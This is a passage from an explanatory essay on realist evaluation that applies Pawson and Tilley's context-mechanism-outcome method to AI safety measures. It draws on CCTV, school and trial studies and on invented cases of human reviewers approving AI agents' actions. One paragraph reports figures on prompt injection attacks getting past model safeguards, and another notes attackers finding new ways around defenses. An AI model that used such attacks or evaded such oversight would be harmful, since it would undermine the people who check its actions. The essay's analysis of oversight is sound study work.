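# Realist evaluation of AI safety measures: judging them by mechanism and context

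## The idea of realist evaluation

Realist evaluation is a way of studying why an intervention works in some places and fails in others. An intervention is anything people do to change an outcome, such as putting up street cameras, passing a law, or training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests. The British sociologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out the method in *Realistic Evaluation* (1997). They wanted to know what works for whom, in what circumstances, and how, whereas most evaluators want to know how much difference an intervention makes. Evaluators have since applied the method to crime prevention, hospitals, schools and energy policy, and a few have begun to apply it to AI.

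One form of human oversight requires a person to approve every decision an AI system makes. Suppose two benefits offices adopt this rule for a system that recommends which claims to refuse. In the first, a caseworker sees twenty recommendations a day, has the claimant's file open, and can overturn a refusal on the spot. In the second, a caseworker sees three hundred and must justify each disagreement in writing, which puts them behind on a monthly target. Caseworkers in the second office soon approve every recommendation. Both offices comply with the rule, but only the first gets any protection from it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) lists workload, organizational incentives and the habit of taking the top-ranked candidate among the links between a system's output and what happens to people, and notes that measuring the model alone does not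 reveal them.

The usual tools of evaluation can blur or miss this difference. An evaluator might compare the offices that adopted the rule with similar cases without the intervention (a comparison group). In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the intervention, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The average effect is the mean difference in outcome between cases with and without the intervention, across everyone studied. If caseworkers in the first office catch 40 of every 100 wrong refusals and those in the second catch none, the average is 20 (given equal numbers of cases), which matches neither office's result.

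AI developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. A benchmark could show how often the benefits system recommends a wrong refusal, but not how caseworkers respond to those recommendations. Red teaming, an organized attempt to make an AI system fail so that its faults can be found and fixed, has a similar limit. A red team may find a serious fault, but what happens next depends on who reads the finding and whether they have the power to act on it.

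In *A brief introduction to realist evaluation*, a guide for Public Health England, Mercer and Lacey (2021) recommend realist evaluation for complex programs with mixed results. They advise against it when the program is simple, when people already understand how and where the program works, or when only the net effect matters.

### Mechanisms acting in contexts

Pawson and Tilley's central claim, from their 1997 book, is that "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts". *Realist evaluation*, a guide from TASO, a British evidence center for higher education, puts this line at the heart of the approach. A mechanism is how an intervention brings about its result, usually through what it offers people and how they reason and respond. (Researchers who study the inside of AI models use the same word in an unrelated sense, for circuits of artificial neurons.) Context means the conditions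 that determine whether a mechanism operates, such as workload, authority, incentives or trust.

The claim rests on a view of how social programs differ from medicines. In *Realist Evaluation*, a later restatement of the method, Pawson and Tilley (2004) contrast two ways of protecting teeth. Fluoride in the water supply works on everyone who swallows it. A campaign to get people to brush twice a day works only if they notice the advice, accept it, remember it and can resist sugar. Drug researchers treat human choice as contamination and use placebos and blinding to keep it out of the result. But a brushing campaign works only through people's choices, so Pawson and Tilley argue that an evaluator who removes choice has removed what the evaluation should explain. Researchers have long disputed whether this argument counts against randomized trials of social programs.

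Their usual example began as a study for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV* (Tilley, 1993) examined closed-circuit television cameras in car parks at six places in England. A camera cannot physically stop anyone from breaking a window, so if thefts fall after a council installs one, somebody must have started to behave differently. Tilley listed nine ways this could happen. The 1997 book named them, and Phillips lists the names in *A Review of CCTV Evaluations*, including "caught in the act", "you've been framed" and "nosy parker". Five of the nine are enough to show the reasoning.

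| How cameras might cut theft | Context it needs | What an evaluator should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest thieves whom the cameras catch | Clear pictures, and a few thieves who commit most of the thefts | Arrests that account for the fall |
| Would-be thieves fear identification and stay away | Thieves who believe the cameras can identify them | A fall without arrests, and less protection in blind spots |
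| Drivers feel safer and use the car park more, and their coming and going puts thieves off | Spare spaces, and turnover through the day | More use, and fewer thefts at busy times than at slack ones |
| Operators send guards to suspicious behavior | Someone at the screens, and guards close by | Guards on the scene when something happens |
| Signs remind drivers to lock up and hide valuables | Drivers who had been careless | Protection in blind spots too |

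The same cameras can therefore work in one car park and have no effect in another. Tilley describes a commuters' car park that fills by half past eight and empties after five. Working hours determine when people use it, so cameras cannot bring in more passers-by. Where the nearest police are some distance away, they cannot arrive in time to help.

The mechanisms predict different traces, shown in the third column, so they can be checked against evidence. At Lewisham, in London, local traders had put three fixed cameras and a dummy camera in a station car park. A silversmith kept the monitor in his basement and glanced at it while he worked. The pictures were so poor that a viewer could hardly recognize a face or read a number plate. Recorded car crimes nonetheless fell from 24 between April and July 1990 to 6 in the same months of 1991. The cameras led to no arrests in eighteen months, so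 arrests cannot explain the fall, and the cameras had hardly ever brought police or guards to the scene. Tilley was left with two possible explanations, that thieves overestimated the cameras or that drivers took more care. But the counts are small and he had no figures for the surrounding area, so he treated even the fall as provisional.

The fall in Hull was steeper and more convincing. Thefts of cars in one car park dropped from 27 to 3, while those in the city center as a whole dropped only from 430 to 406. Use of the car park rose by about 8.5 percent, which Tilley judged too little for extra passers-by to explain the fall in thefts. He could not otherwise say how the cameras had worked.

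The neatest evidence comes from a leisure center near Wolverhampton, where staff pointed the single camera at the car park during the day and at the roof after closing time. Before they installed it, 17 of 22 car crimes with a known time happened before eight in the evening, compared with 5 of 13 afterwards. Thieves who had noticed where the camera pointed would produce this shift to later hours, but a general decline in crime would not. The numbers are again small, and use of the center had fallen by 28 percent.

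The effect could also wear off. In Hartlepool, car parks with cameras did clearly better on thefts from cars for nine months, but then the figures began to drift back toward the local trend. Tilley attributed this to deterrence fading once thieves doubt that anyone will catch them. Pawson and Tilley later described youths who adapted to cameras by staging mock fights in front of them for the pleasure of wasting police time.

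A council that knows which mechanism made its cameras effective knows what to buy. If thieves stayed away because they feared being identified, cheap cameras will do, along with signs and a burst of publicity whenever the fear fades. If the cameras worked by leading to arrests, the council needs sharp pictures and people to watch them. But Phillips found that most studies of cameras had collected data relevant to only a few of the nine mechanisms, so researchers could only speculate about others, such as reminders to drivers. Pawson and Tilley also concede that an evaluator can always think of another explanation, and they advise narrowing down the rival explanations as far as the data allow.

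### From a hunch to a testable statement

Realist evaluators write each such explanation as a CMO configuration, a testable statement that in context C, mechanism M produces outcome O. One for Lewisham might be that where local people know about the cameras but not how bad the pictures are (C), would-be thieves fear identification and stay away (M), and car crime falls (O). One for the benefits offices might be that where caseworkers have time to open the file and authority to overturn a refusal (C), the duty to approve leads them to check the system's reasons (M), and fewer wrong refusals go out (O). An evaluator can say in advance what evidence would show either statement to be false.

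A program theory is the full set of claims about how an intervention is supposed to work and where it will fail. It usually includes many configurations, because a program involves many decisions, each based on a guess about people. Pawson and Tilley illustrate this with the American laws that require officials to tell a neighborhood when a sex offender moves in. One decision is where the neighborhood ends. Some authorities measured a radius in yards, others looked at a map and used their judgment, and one official said his county went by how far the offender had to travel to buy cigarettes.

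### Resources and reasoning

In practice evaluators often struggle to tell a mechanism from a context, or from the intervention itself. Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2015), in *What’s in a mechanism?*, ran into this trouble while evaluating end-of-life care in 14 English general practices. Their answer was to split the mechanism into the resources that an intervention offers and the reasoning with which people respond. Pawson and Tilley's formula had been context + mechanism = outcome. The revised one reads:

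M (resources) + C → M (reasoning) = O

Somebody introduces a resource into an existing context. The resource and the context together change how people reason, so they act differently, which leads to an outcome. The mechanism consists of the resource and the change in reasoning, which always occur together.

All 14 practices kept a register of patients nearing death, and all of them registered fewer patients with other illnesses than patients with cancer. At first Dalkin and colleagues could not decide whether the context was care homes, the course of the illnesses, or the awkwardness of the register. They resolved this by splitting the mechanism into resource and reasoning. The resource was the register, and the context was older patients whose illnesses took an unpredictable course, with steep declines and then real recoveries. The reasoning was that staff worried about registering people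 who seemed fairly well and did not want to overfill the list, so they registered fewer of these patients.

Staff with more experience of such illnesses felt less of this anxiety, and it grew as a patient's illness went on. Because reasoning can vary by degree in this way, Dalkin and colleagues compare it to a dimmer switch. They object to the common talk of mechanisms that "fire", which goes back to Pawson and Tilley's analogy with gunpowder. In the original analogy, the mechanism is the powder's chemical composition, and the context includes dryness and oxygen. The British government's *Supplementary Guide* to realist evaluation instead makes the spark the mechanism, which shows how easily the terms get confused. In the 2015 scheme, the spark would be the resource and the composition would correspond to a person's reasoning, so each version identifies only one of the mechanism's two parts.

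In the approval rule, the resource is the duty and power to approve, which an office can supply by changing its procedures. No procedure directly supplies the reasoning, which is what a caseworker then thinks, such as "I should look at this one" or "the system is usually right and I have two hundred left".

### How this differs from results by subgroup

Many ordinary studies already report that an intervention worked better for some groups than for others. When the size or sign of an effect varies with a measured feature of the cases, statisticians call that feature a moderator. Suppose a study of the approval rule found that it caught more errors in rural offices than in urban ones. Location would then be a moderator, which might be useful to know, but the finding wouldn't explain why the results differed. If rural caseworkers catch more errors because they have fewer cases, a rural office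 that loses half its staff will lose the benefit and an urban office that hires will gain it, but someone who knew only the subgroup result would predict neither change.

Pawson and Tilley warn that sex, age, class and ethnicity are at best rough indicators of context. *Protocol for a realist evaluation of a COPD clinical pathway in Saskatchewan*, a plan for a study of lung-disease care in Canada, describes context as the features of a setting that shape the mechanism, so the setting's name or location is not enough to identify it.

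Realist evaluators also compare subgroups, and Pawson and Tilley call this their primary tactic. But according to BetterEvaluation's online guide *Realist evaluation*, they choose the subgroups based on the program theory and compare them within the same program, usually without a separate comparison group. In the offices, that would mean sorting caseworkers by caseload and by their power to overturn a refusal, because those conditions are part of the theory, and then asking them to explain their approvals.

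### Why the question arises for AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, describes the same variation in AI safety measures. Its Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness "varies across time and applications". It attributes the gaps in evidence partly to developers building and releasing models so fast that researchers have trouble testing safeguards under realistic conditions or collecting systematic data on how they perform.

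Prompt injection attacks, in which someone feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards, show how much a condition can matter. According to developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the attacks' success rate fell slowly, but attackers who had ten tries still got through about half the time. Judging such a safeguard therefore requires knowing how many tries the attacker gets.

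Some AI safety measures are more like fluoride in drinking water than toothbrushing, in that they depend little on what people think or do. When developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data, the model lacks that knowledge whatever its users think. Human approval, by contrast, works only through the person who approves. But people's responses eventually affect even the technical measures. Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who keep finding new ways past defenses, much as the youths in front of the town-center cameras learned the cameras' limits.

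There are few realist studies of AI. Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, used the method to review 21 studies of public bodies, and *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* gathers theories for a realist evaluation of AI in pathology, the laboratory diagnosis of disease. Both concern how organizations govern or adopt AI, not safety training or red teaming. Most evidence on AI safety measures comes from researchers who used other methods. A reader can look for mechanisms and contexts in their results and propose a CMO configuration, but can test it only where the researchers recorded the conditions people worked under and how those people responded.

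## What a randomized trial shows and what it leaves out

The randomized trial is the most trusted of those other methods. Suppose a company has an AI system that sends emails, changes records and issues refunds, and its managers want to know whether requiring a person to approve each risky action would reduce the number of harmful ones. If they compared teams that chose to adopt this rule with teams that did not, they would mistake the effects of care for effects of the rule, because careful teams would probably adopt it sooner and have fewer accidents anyway. If the managers instead toss a coin to decide whether each team gets the rule, careful teams are as likely to end up in one group as in the other.

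Each team has two possible results over the next year: Y(1), its rate of harmful actions with the rule, and Y(0), its rate without. The effect of the rule on that team is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because a team spends the year either with the rule or without it. But a coin toss has no connection with a team's habits, so the teams with the rule give a fair estimate of the average Y(1) for all the teams, and the others give a fair estimate of the average Y(0). Subtracting one from the other gives the average effect:

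average result with the rule − average result without it ≈ average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The great advantage of a trial over other comparisons is that the managers do not need to know or measure what makes a team careful. The approximation sign allows for chance differences between the two groups. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright stress that randomization would make these differences cancel out over many repetitions, but does not make the groups in any one trial alike. With ten teams in each group, three reckless ones can easily end up together.

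The result is still only an average, and like the one for the two benefits offices it can hide large differences between teams.

### One rule, two averages

When an intervention has different effects in different contexts, the average depends on how common each context is:

average effect = Σ (share of cases in context c × effect in context c)

Suppose the review rule changes harmful actions by −12 per 1,000 where reviewers get feedback on their past decisions. Where reviewers are overloaded it changes them by +4, because they approve everything and their colleagues, trusting the review, stop checking for themselves. (All these figures are invented.) In a company where 75 percent of actions go through reviewers with feedback and 25 percent through overloaded ones, the average effect is

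0.75 × (−12) + 0.25 × (+4) = −9 + 1 = −8

In a company with the opposite mix it is

0.25 × (−12) + 0.75 × (+4) = −3 + 3 = 0

Two evaluators could run flawless trials of the same rule, and one could report that it works while the other reports that it does nothing. The managers of the first company could not tell from their result of −8 that the rule had made a quarter of their system's actions more dangerous. Statisticians call real variation of this kind, beyond what chance would produce, heterogeneity. Pooled studies of people working with AI systems contain a good deal of it.

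*Realist randomised controlled trials* (Bonell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2012) recounts a case that Pawson and Tilley used to argue against trials. In Minneapolis, researchers randomly assigned some domestic violence suspects to arrest, and police later received fewer repeat calls about them. Later studies of mandatory arrest had mixed results, and violence increased in some of them. Pawson and Tilley suggested that arrest shames a man into changing if his job, family and neighbors give him a reputation to lose, and that cities differ in how many such men they have.

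### What the mechanism adds to the subgroups

An evaluator who suspects that the rule's effect depends on feedback can report results separately for reviewers with and without it. Assignment to the rule is still random within each group, so −12 and +4 are both unbiased estimates, though less precise ones. But the trial did not randomize feedback. Offices that provide it may also pay better or keep their staff longer, and either could be why the rule works there. The trial would show that the rule does more good in offices with feedback, but not that feedback is the reason.

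The two groups in the example also differ in two ways, since one has feedback and the other has too much work. So a manager can't use the figures to predict what would happen in an office with both feedback and too much work, or to choose between paying for feedback and hiring more reviewers.

Knowing the mechanism can settle such questions. Perhaps feedback works because reviewers learn which errors they tend to miss and start looking for them. Reviewers would then need time as well as information, so feedback would be wasted on an overloaded office until someone shortened the queue. Or perhaps it works because reviewers know that somebody checks their decisions. Then even hurried reviewers might take more care, and occasional spot checks could do the same job for less money. Learning would reduce errors gradually, and mainly the kinds the feedback covered, whereas knowing that somebody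 checks would reduce all kinds from the first week.

An evaluator who knows which explanation holds can also make a prediction about a setting nobody has studied, such as a night shift with few actions to review and no feedback. If reviewers improve by learning, those on the night shift will have time to look but will keep missing the same errors, and the rule will do little good until they start getting feedback. The prediction might be wrong, but an evaluator with only the two subgroup figures could not make one, because the night shift belongs to neither group.

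### The price of testing a difference

Most trials are too small to test whether an effect differs between contexts. The reason is arithmetic. Let N people take part, half with the intervention and half without, and let σ² be the variance of the outcome (a measure of how widely people's results spread). The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people, so its variance is

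2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

If the same N people are divided equally between two contexts, the effect in each context compares two groups of N/4 and has a variance of 8σ²/N. The difference between the two effects, called an interaction, therefore has a variance of 16σ²/N. That is four times the variance of the average effect, so the standard error is twice as large. To detect an interaction as large as the average effect, the evaluator needs about four times as many people. Detecting an interaction half that size requires halving the standard error again, which takes about sixteen times as many people. If a trial needed 1,000 people to detect the average effect, it would need 4,000 for the larger interaction and 16,000 for the smaller.

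The review rule is an unusually easy case because the effects in its two contexts differ by 16, while its average effect with an even mix of reviewers would be −4. A quarter of the original sample would therefore be enough to detect the difference. But an intervention seldom helps this much in one context and harms this much in another. More often it works somewhat better in one than in the other, and then the sixteenfold figure is closer. If the context belongs to a whole office or school, the evaluator needs more offices or schools, and adding people to the existing ones helps much less. Testing many contexts also risks false positives. With twenty tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, one will on average look significant even if none of the contexts matters. Evaluators therefore have to choose a few contexts in advance, and they can use a program theory to do so.

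Combining many trials gives reviewers a larger sample, but they still depend on what the trials recorded. Fletcher, Jamal and colleagues (2016), in *Realist complex intervention science*, describe two reviews, one of school environments and one of youth programs, whose teams first used theory to choose which moderators to test. Neither team could run the tests because the trials had not reported the necessary data. Pearson, Negus and colleagues (2026), in *School-based anti-bullying interventions*, reviewed 17 randomized trials and found the strongest support for programs that involve the whole school. Results varied, though, and the reviewers could say only that staff engagement, school context and the quality of delivery might partly explain why. They ask future evaluators to study how, for whom and under what conditions such programs work.

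### Carrying a result somewhere else

Someone who reads a trial usually wants to use its result in another place. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and the economist Jeremy Hardie argue that a good trial supports the claim that an intervention worked where the researchers ran it. To conclude that it will also work somewhere else, a policymaker needs reasons to believe that it can play the same causal role there and that the necessary support factors are present.

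A support factor is anything besides the intervention that must be present for it to have its effect. A struck match, for example, needs oxygen to light. In the 1980s researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned young children to smaller classes, and the children's test scores rose. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996 and got disappointing results. Smaller classes mean more classes, and California did not have enough qualified teachers or spare rooms for them, so schools hired people with little training and took over space used for other things. The Tennessee result was sound, but it depended on support factors that California lacked.

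Another of their cases shows why the policymaker must also describe the causal role correctly. A nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers how to feed young children and provided extra food, and the children did better. A similar program in Bangladesh achieved little. In many rural households there, men did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so the program had taught someone with little control over the child's food. "Teach the mother" held only in Tamil Nadu, but "teach whoever obtains and shares out the food, provided they want the child to thrive" might have held in both places. Cartwright and Hardie did not write as realist evaluators, but their support factors are close to what Pawson and Tilley mean by context, and the broader description of the causal role functions as a mechanism.

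Deaton and Cartwright allow that an evaluator can sometimes carry a result over by changing the weights in the averaging formula. If a third company sends 40 percent of actions through reviewers with feedback and 60 percent through overloaded ones, the forecast for the review rule is

0.40 × (−12) + 0.60 × (+4) = −2.4

This is legitimate only if the evaluator has identified the contexts that matter and the effect within each stays the same in the new company. The original trial cannot establish either condition. In their view, repeating the trial does not establish them either. They borrow Bertrand Russell's example of the chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, and is right every morning until the farmer wrings its neck. They think trials contribute most as part of a longer research program into why things work.

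Bonell and colleagues' 2012 paper gives an example in which a change of context may have turned a benefit into harm. A youth program that combined mentoring, extra teaching and group activities reduced teenage pregnancies in New York City, but a similar program in England may have increased them. The New York activities were in addition to school, whereas the English ones often replaced it, so young people in England may have missed lessons and felt labeled. The New York program also took in everyone in a poor neighborhood, while the English one selected individuals whom staff thought were at risk and may have introduced them to one another.

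### The dispute over realist trials

Pawson and Tilley see such reversals as a reason to give up trials. They say that trials rest on a "successionist" idea of cause, in which one event regularly follows another, and that this idea leaves out what makes the second event happen. They point to the physicist Christiaan Huygens, who explained the motion of pendulums without a control group.

Bonell, Fletcher and colleagues agree that evaluators should ask what works for whom, but they want to answer the question inside a trial. They reply that nobody can isolate a health program from everything else that goes on in a village, as a physicist can isolate gravity from other forces, so the evaluator needs a second group of villages where everything else goes on without the program. On this view, a trial with a control group still includes the context, since both groups have it.

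Bonell and colleagues conclude that a realist evaluation without a comparison can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is probable. Their example is a South African program that combined small loans, health education and community projects to prevent HIV. Without a control group, an evaluator might find that HIV rates fell in villages where most new infections were among women under 20 and many girls dropped out of school. This would suggest that extra income protects girls by keeping them in school. But the organizers might have picked the villages most determined to fight HIV, or villages with unusually high rates that would have fallen anyway. Bonell and colleagues add that Pawson and Tilley's own examples usually contain a comparison. For instance, Tilley compared thefts in the Hull car park with those in the city center as a whole.

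They therefore proposed "realist trials". Evaluators would test the parts of an intervention separately and together. They would measure the intermediate changes that the theory predicts, and use interviews to form hypotheses and later surveys to test them. Several teams would run coordinated trials in contrasting places, using the same measures. These trials would test the program theory as well as whether one program worked.

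Marchal, Westhorp, Pawson and four colleagues (2013) rejected the idea of a realist RCT in a reply, *Realist RCTs of complex interventions*, whose subtitle calls the idea an oxymoron. They argued that evidence on mechanisms is "lost in the aggregation process required to give RCTs their power". A study of delivery attached to a trial could show how fully staff carried out an intervention and in what setting, but not why people responded to it as they did.

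Jamal, Fletcher and colleagues (2015) published a plan for a realist trial in English schools in *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories*. Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Can "realist" randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, objected that all but one of the plan's "mechanisms" were activities, such as things staff would do. The exception was the growing commitment of pupils who had lost interest in school. Van Belle and colleagues also objected to the planned use of mediation analysis, which checks whether an intermediate measure accounts for an intervention's effect on the final outcome. They see a mechanism as an unseen response to what an intervention offers, so they don't accept a variable placed between cause and effect as a substitute. They were willing to use numbers as partial signs that a mechanism was present, but they thought a trial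 could test only a few simple CMO configurations at a time and that most health interventions involve many.

Bonell, Warren and colleagues replied in *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations* (2016). They accepted that an intervention provides only resources and that mechanisms depend on what people do with them. The team later admitted that its early papers had got this wrong. They said that they too treated survey scores as indirect signs of something unobserved. They called randomization "philosophically trivial", a practical way to make groups comparable. Pawson and Tilley had praised a study that compared prisoners' reoffending with rates predicted from past records, and Bonell and colleagues asked why a comparison should stop being realist once people were assigned to groups at random.

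Nobody in the exchange answered that question well, but the trialists have the better logical case. Evaluators can randomly assign schools to a program and still ask the pupils why they changed. Another part of the trialists' reply is weaker. Bonell and colleagues wrote that if the predicted pattern failed to appear, the mechanism might still exist, either dormant in that context or canceled by another mechanism. That may be true, but it could excuse any failed prediction. The prediction is tested only if the evaluator has named the context in advance and measured it. The trial that Jamal and colleagues had planned provides evidence on whether a trial can do this in practice for more than a few simple configurations.

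### The INCLUSIVE trial

The INCLUSIVE trial tested Learning Together, a program against bullying and aggression in secondary schools. Each school received training for staff, lesson plans on social and emotional skills, an annual report on a survey of its pupils, and an outside facilitator for the first two years. Staff and pupils formed an action group to review the school's rules and decide what to change. Teachers learned restorative practice, in which someone who has hurt another person meets them, hears how they were affected and tries to make amends.

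The researchers recruited 40 state schools in south-east England and assigned 20 to the program and 20 to carry on as usual for three years. *Modifying the secondary school environment to reduce bullying and aggression* (Bonell, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 40 were similar in size, deprivation and exam results to the 450 eligible schools that did not take part. However, government inspectors were more likely to have rated the participating schools good or outstanding. The team had also excluded schools with the lowest rating, because the emergency measures in those schools would probably have interfered. This made sense for testing whether the program could work, but it removed some of the contexts where a realist evaluator would most expect it to fail.

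*Effects of the Learning Together intervention on bullying and aggression* (Bonell, Allen and colleagues, 2018) reports the main results, from nearly 6,000 pupils at the end of the three years. Pupils rated their experience of being bullied on a scale from 0 to 3, according to *Whole school programme can have a small effect on reducing bullying*, a summary from NIHR, the trial's main funder.

| Outcome after three years | Control schools | Learning Together schools | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
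|---|---|---|---|
| Being bullied | 0.34 | 0.29 | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.001) |
| Aggressive behavior | 4.33 | 4.04 | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.18) |

The effect on bullying was small, at 0.08 of a standard deviation, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero. The researchers found no clear effect on aggression, and no effect on either measure after two years. Some other differences were larger. Pupils in Learning Together schools had about half the odds of having tried or been offered illegal drugs (an odds ratio of 0.51), and lower odds of regular smoking (0.58) and contact with the police (0.74). The team tested many outcomes, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The program cost an extra £58 per pupil. The trial may also understate the program's effect because some control schools used restorative practice too, as the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine acknowledges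 in its announcement, *Making UK schools more inclusive places could help reduce bullying*.

The team then tested its theory, and the early predictions did badly. The researchers had reasoned that pupils from poorer families often feel that school is not for them, so a program that built commitment to school should help them most. Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell (2022), in *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?*, a review of the whole effort, report that it did not help these pupils most. The team had also expected that by the second year the program would improve the school's climate and organization and draw pupils away from delinquent friends, and that these changes would reduce bullying by the third. Only contact with delinquent friends had changed by the second year, and adjusting for the intermediate measures did not shrink the program's effect on bullying. Across all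 the schools together, the researchers found no sign of the mechanism they had started with.

Interviews gave them better hypotheses. *Methodological reflections on using qualitative research to explore the causal mechanisms*, a paper on this part of the work, describes a boy who had helped to photograph another boy on the toilet. He said that he would normally have complained about his punishment, but when he saw the victim crying at the restorative meeting he felt that what he had done was really wrong. Other pupils said that working with teachers on the action group made them want to work harder in class. This seemed to happen only where senior staff led the group, since only they had the authority to make sure that people came. From such accounts in three schools the team drew three mechanisms, each with its own context:

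- Pupils who help to run the school come to feel that they belong there, provided that it has good leadership, an inclusive ethos and few other crises.
- Restorative practice teaches pupils to handle conflict, in schools where many of them lack the skill.
- Aggressive pupils face their victims and change, in schools with a lot of bullying and committed staff.

The team used trial data to test the idea about belonging in *Moderated mediation analyses to assess intervention mechanisms for impacts on victimisation* (Melendez-Torres, Warren and colleagues, 2021). They measured pupils' sense of belonging after two years, and bullying and wellbeing after three. Across all schools, belonging did not account for any of the effects. It did account for effects in schools with outstanding leadership, in those with below-median bullying at the start, and in those with above-median inclusiveness. This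 pattern matched the hypothesis, and an average across all schools would have hidden it.

The link between belonging and reduced bullying is still weaker evidence than the main result. A finding that is significant in one set of schools and not in another does not establish that the two sets differ, which would require a test of the interaction. The trial also did not randomly assign pupils to feel that they belonged. Those who did may already have had friends or teachers who protected them from bullying, so this link has the same weakness as a comparison between teams that chose the review rule and teams that did not. The program also reduced bullying in schools where belonging played no part. Melendez-Torres and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms may have been at work there, but their analysis does not identify them.

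To look for those other mechanisms, the team used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each school as a combination of conditions and looks for combinations associated with success. Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell (2022), in *Using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to explore causal pathways to reduced bullying*, checked all 40 schools for signs of the three mechanisms. They found 15 combinations, in 19 schools, that were associated with a substantial fall in bullying. Almost every school with one of these combinations had such a fall, but the combinations accounted for only about 62 percent of the reduction. The near-perfect match is also less impressive than it sounds, because with 15 combinations among 19 schools, at least eleven of the combinations described a single successful school.

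The evidence supported the predicted contexts less than the predicted mechanisms. Participation could rise in schools with no tradition of involving pupils in decisions. High bullying at the start was expected to suit restorative meetings, but it appeared in five of the combinations that failed, and the combination that explained most of the success had no such history. Warren and colleagues concluded that the contexts mattered less than the mechanisms, and that a wide range of schools could therefore benefit. They also described their configurations as generally supported, but this is generous because a configuration is a claim about context as well as mechanism. Some schools with identical combinations had opposite results, which the team could explain only by adding conditions until something fitted.

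Bullying scores changed by between −62 and +7 percent across the 40 schools in the Learning Together trial, and many control schools improved too. Someone who studied only the program schools could have credited the program with the whole fall in bullying. The control schools also showed signs of the same mechanisms (58 times, against 63 in the program schools), which suggests that other policies can trigger them. This supports the general theory about schools, but it also means that the mechanisms alone do not explain what the program added.

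Some questions remained open for reasons unrelated to randomization. The surveys did not measure several mechanisms that emerged later from the interviews. To study empathy and accepting responsibility, Warren and colleagues had to turn interview remarks into scores, which they could do for only 14 schools. Many of the analyses were not in the original protocol, and the team tested hypotheses on data from the same trial that had suggested them. Warren and colleagues ask future trialists to plan such tests from the start. The main difficulty, which Van Belle and colleagues had foreseen, was that forty schools were barely enough to detect the average effect on bullying and far too few to distinguish three mechanisms in several kinds of school.

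A second trial, of a revised program, is now under way. It will involve 140 schools, with delivery from September 2026 to July 2030 and a report due in summer 2031, according to *Learning Together for Mental Health*, the Education Endowment Foundation's page for schools wishing to join. The developers have replaced the lessons on social and emotional skills. In Warren and colleagues' analysis, those lessons appeared in only one of the combinations that improved pupils' social skills and in half of those that did not. A later analysis of the first trial found that pupils in Learning Together schools made about two months' extra progress in their exams at 16. *Learning Together for Mental Health Evaluation Protocol*, the trial plan by Ozan, Deighton and colleagues (2026), reports no evidence that less bullying explained this gain. The evaluators will therefore look for other explanations through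 yearly teacher surveys and case studies in six schools.

A trial would need about 160 schools to measure a difference in effect between two equally common kinds of school as precisely as INCLUSIVE measured its average effect on bullying. The new trial has close to that many, but its evaluators chose the number to detect an average effect on exam results of at least 0.14 standard deviations. Any difference between kinds of school that is smaller than the average effect will again be hard to detect.

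## How a realist evaluation is carried out

A realist evaluator writes down a theory of how the intervention works, collects data chosen to test it, revises the theory and collects more data. This is meant to avoid a problem the INCLUSIVE team had. The team formed its best hypotheses from interviews after it had decided what its surveys would measure, so it could not test several of them properly. Louart, Baldé and colleagues (2023), in their handbook chapter *Realist Evaluation*, stress that the approach is not tied to any one method. But the evaluator needs some qualitative evidence of how people reasoned and some data on outcomes, so nobody can complete a realist evaluation before the intervention has run.

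The following invented example, with invented figures, illustrates the steps. A company uses AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to pay suppliers and change customer records. Employees called owners write the agents' instructions and decide what each agent may do. After an agent pays several invoices twice, the company requires a second employee, the reviewer, to approve every large payment and every deletion of a record. A year later, the directors ask whether the rule works.

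### Drawing out the program theory

The company's policy doesn't explain how human approval will prevent costly mistakes, so the evaluator asks the people who wrote it what they expected to happen. The engineer who built the approval screen assumed that reviewers would compare each request with the invoice. The head of risk mostly wanted a named person to answer for every action. Both supported the rule, but they were counting on different responses from staff. The evaluator also reads incident reports and research on similar rules elsewhere.

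This step can produce far more ideas than anyone could test. *Applying a realist evaluation to an intervention in children's social care* (Bernheim, Stabler and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from Exeter and Cardiff universities handled this. The team studied a new way for English local authorities to respond when they believe a child is at risk of serious harm. Normally, professionals hold a conference and write a plan to protect the child. In the alternative, called Safeguarding Family Group Conferencing, an independent coordinator brings relatives and friends together to write their own plan, and the professionals accept it unless they think it leaves the child at risk.

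The team started from a small pilot and from WWCSC's *Shared Decision Making Rapid Realist Review*, which drew a first theory from 17 studies. They then interviewed 14 professionals and wrote 240 "if … then" statements. They merged these into 18 and kept the nine that their advisory group of practitioners, academics and people with experience of children's services had called the most important. The researchers admit that this meant dropping many early hunches.

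### Writing rival configurations

The evaluator at the company chooses three CMO configurations and writes down what evidence to expect if each is true and what result would count against it. Part of the evidence comes from planted errors, which are faulty requests that the evaluator adds to the queue, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank details do not match. If a reviewer approves one, software blocks the action. The reversal rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers reject.

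| | Careful checking | Routine approval | Delegation of responsibility to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Short queues, and reviewers who can open the records and reject a request without penalty | Long queues, and agents that are nearly always right | Managers blame the reviewer, and no longer the owner, when an action goes wrong |
| Mechanism | Reviewers treat the decision as their own and compare the request with the records | Reviewers expect the next request to be as sound as the last hundred and stop looking | Owners count on the reviewer to find mistakes and take less care over the agent's instructions |
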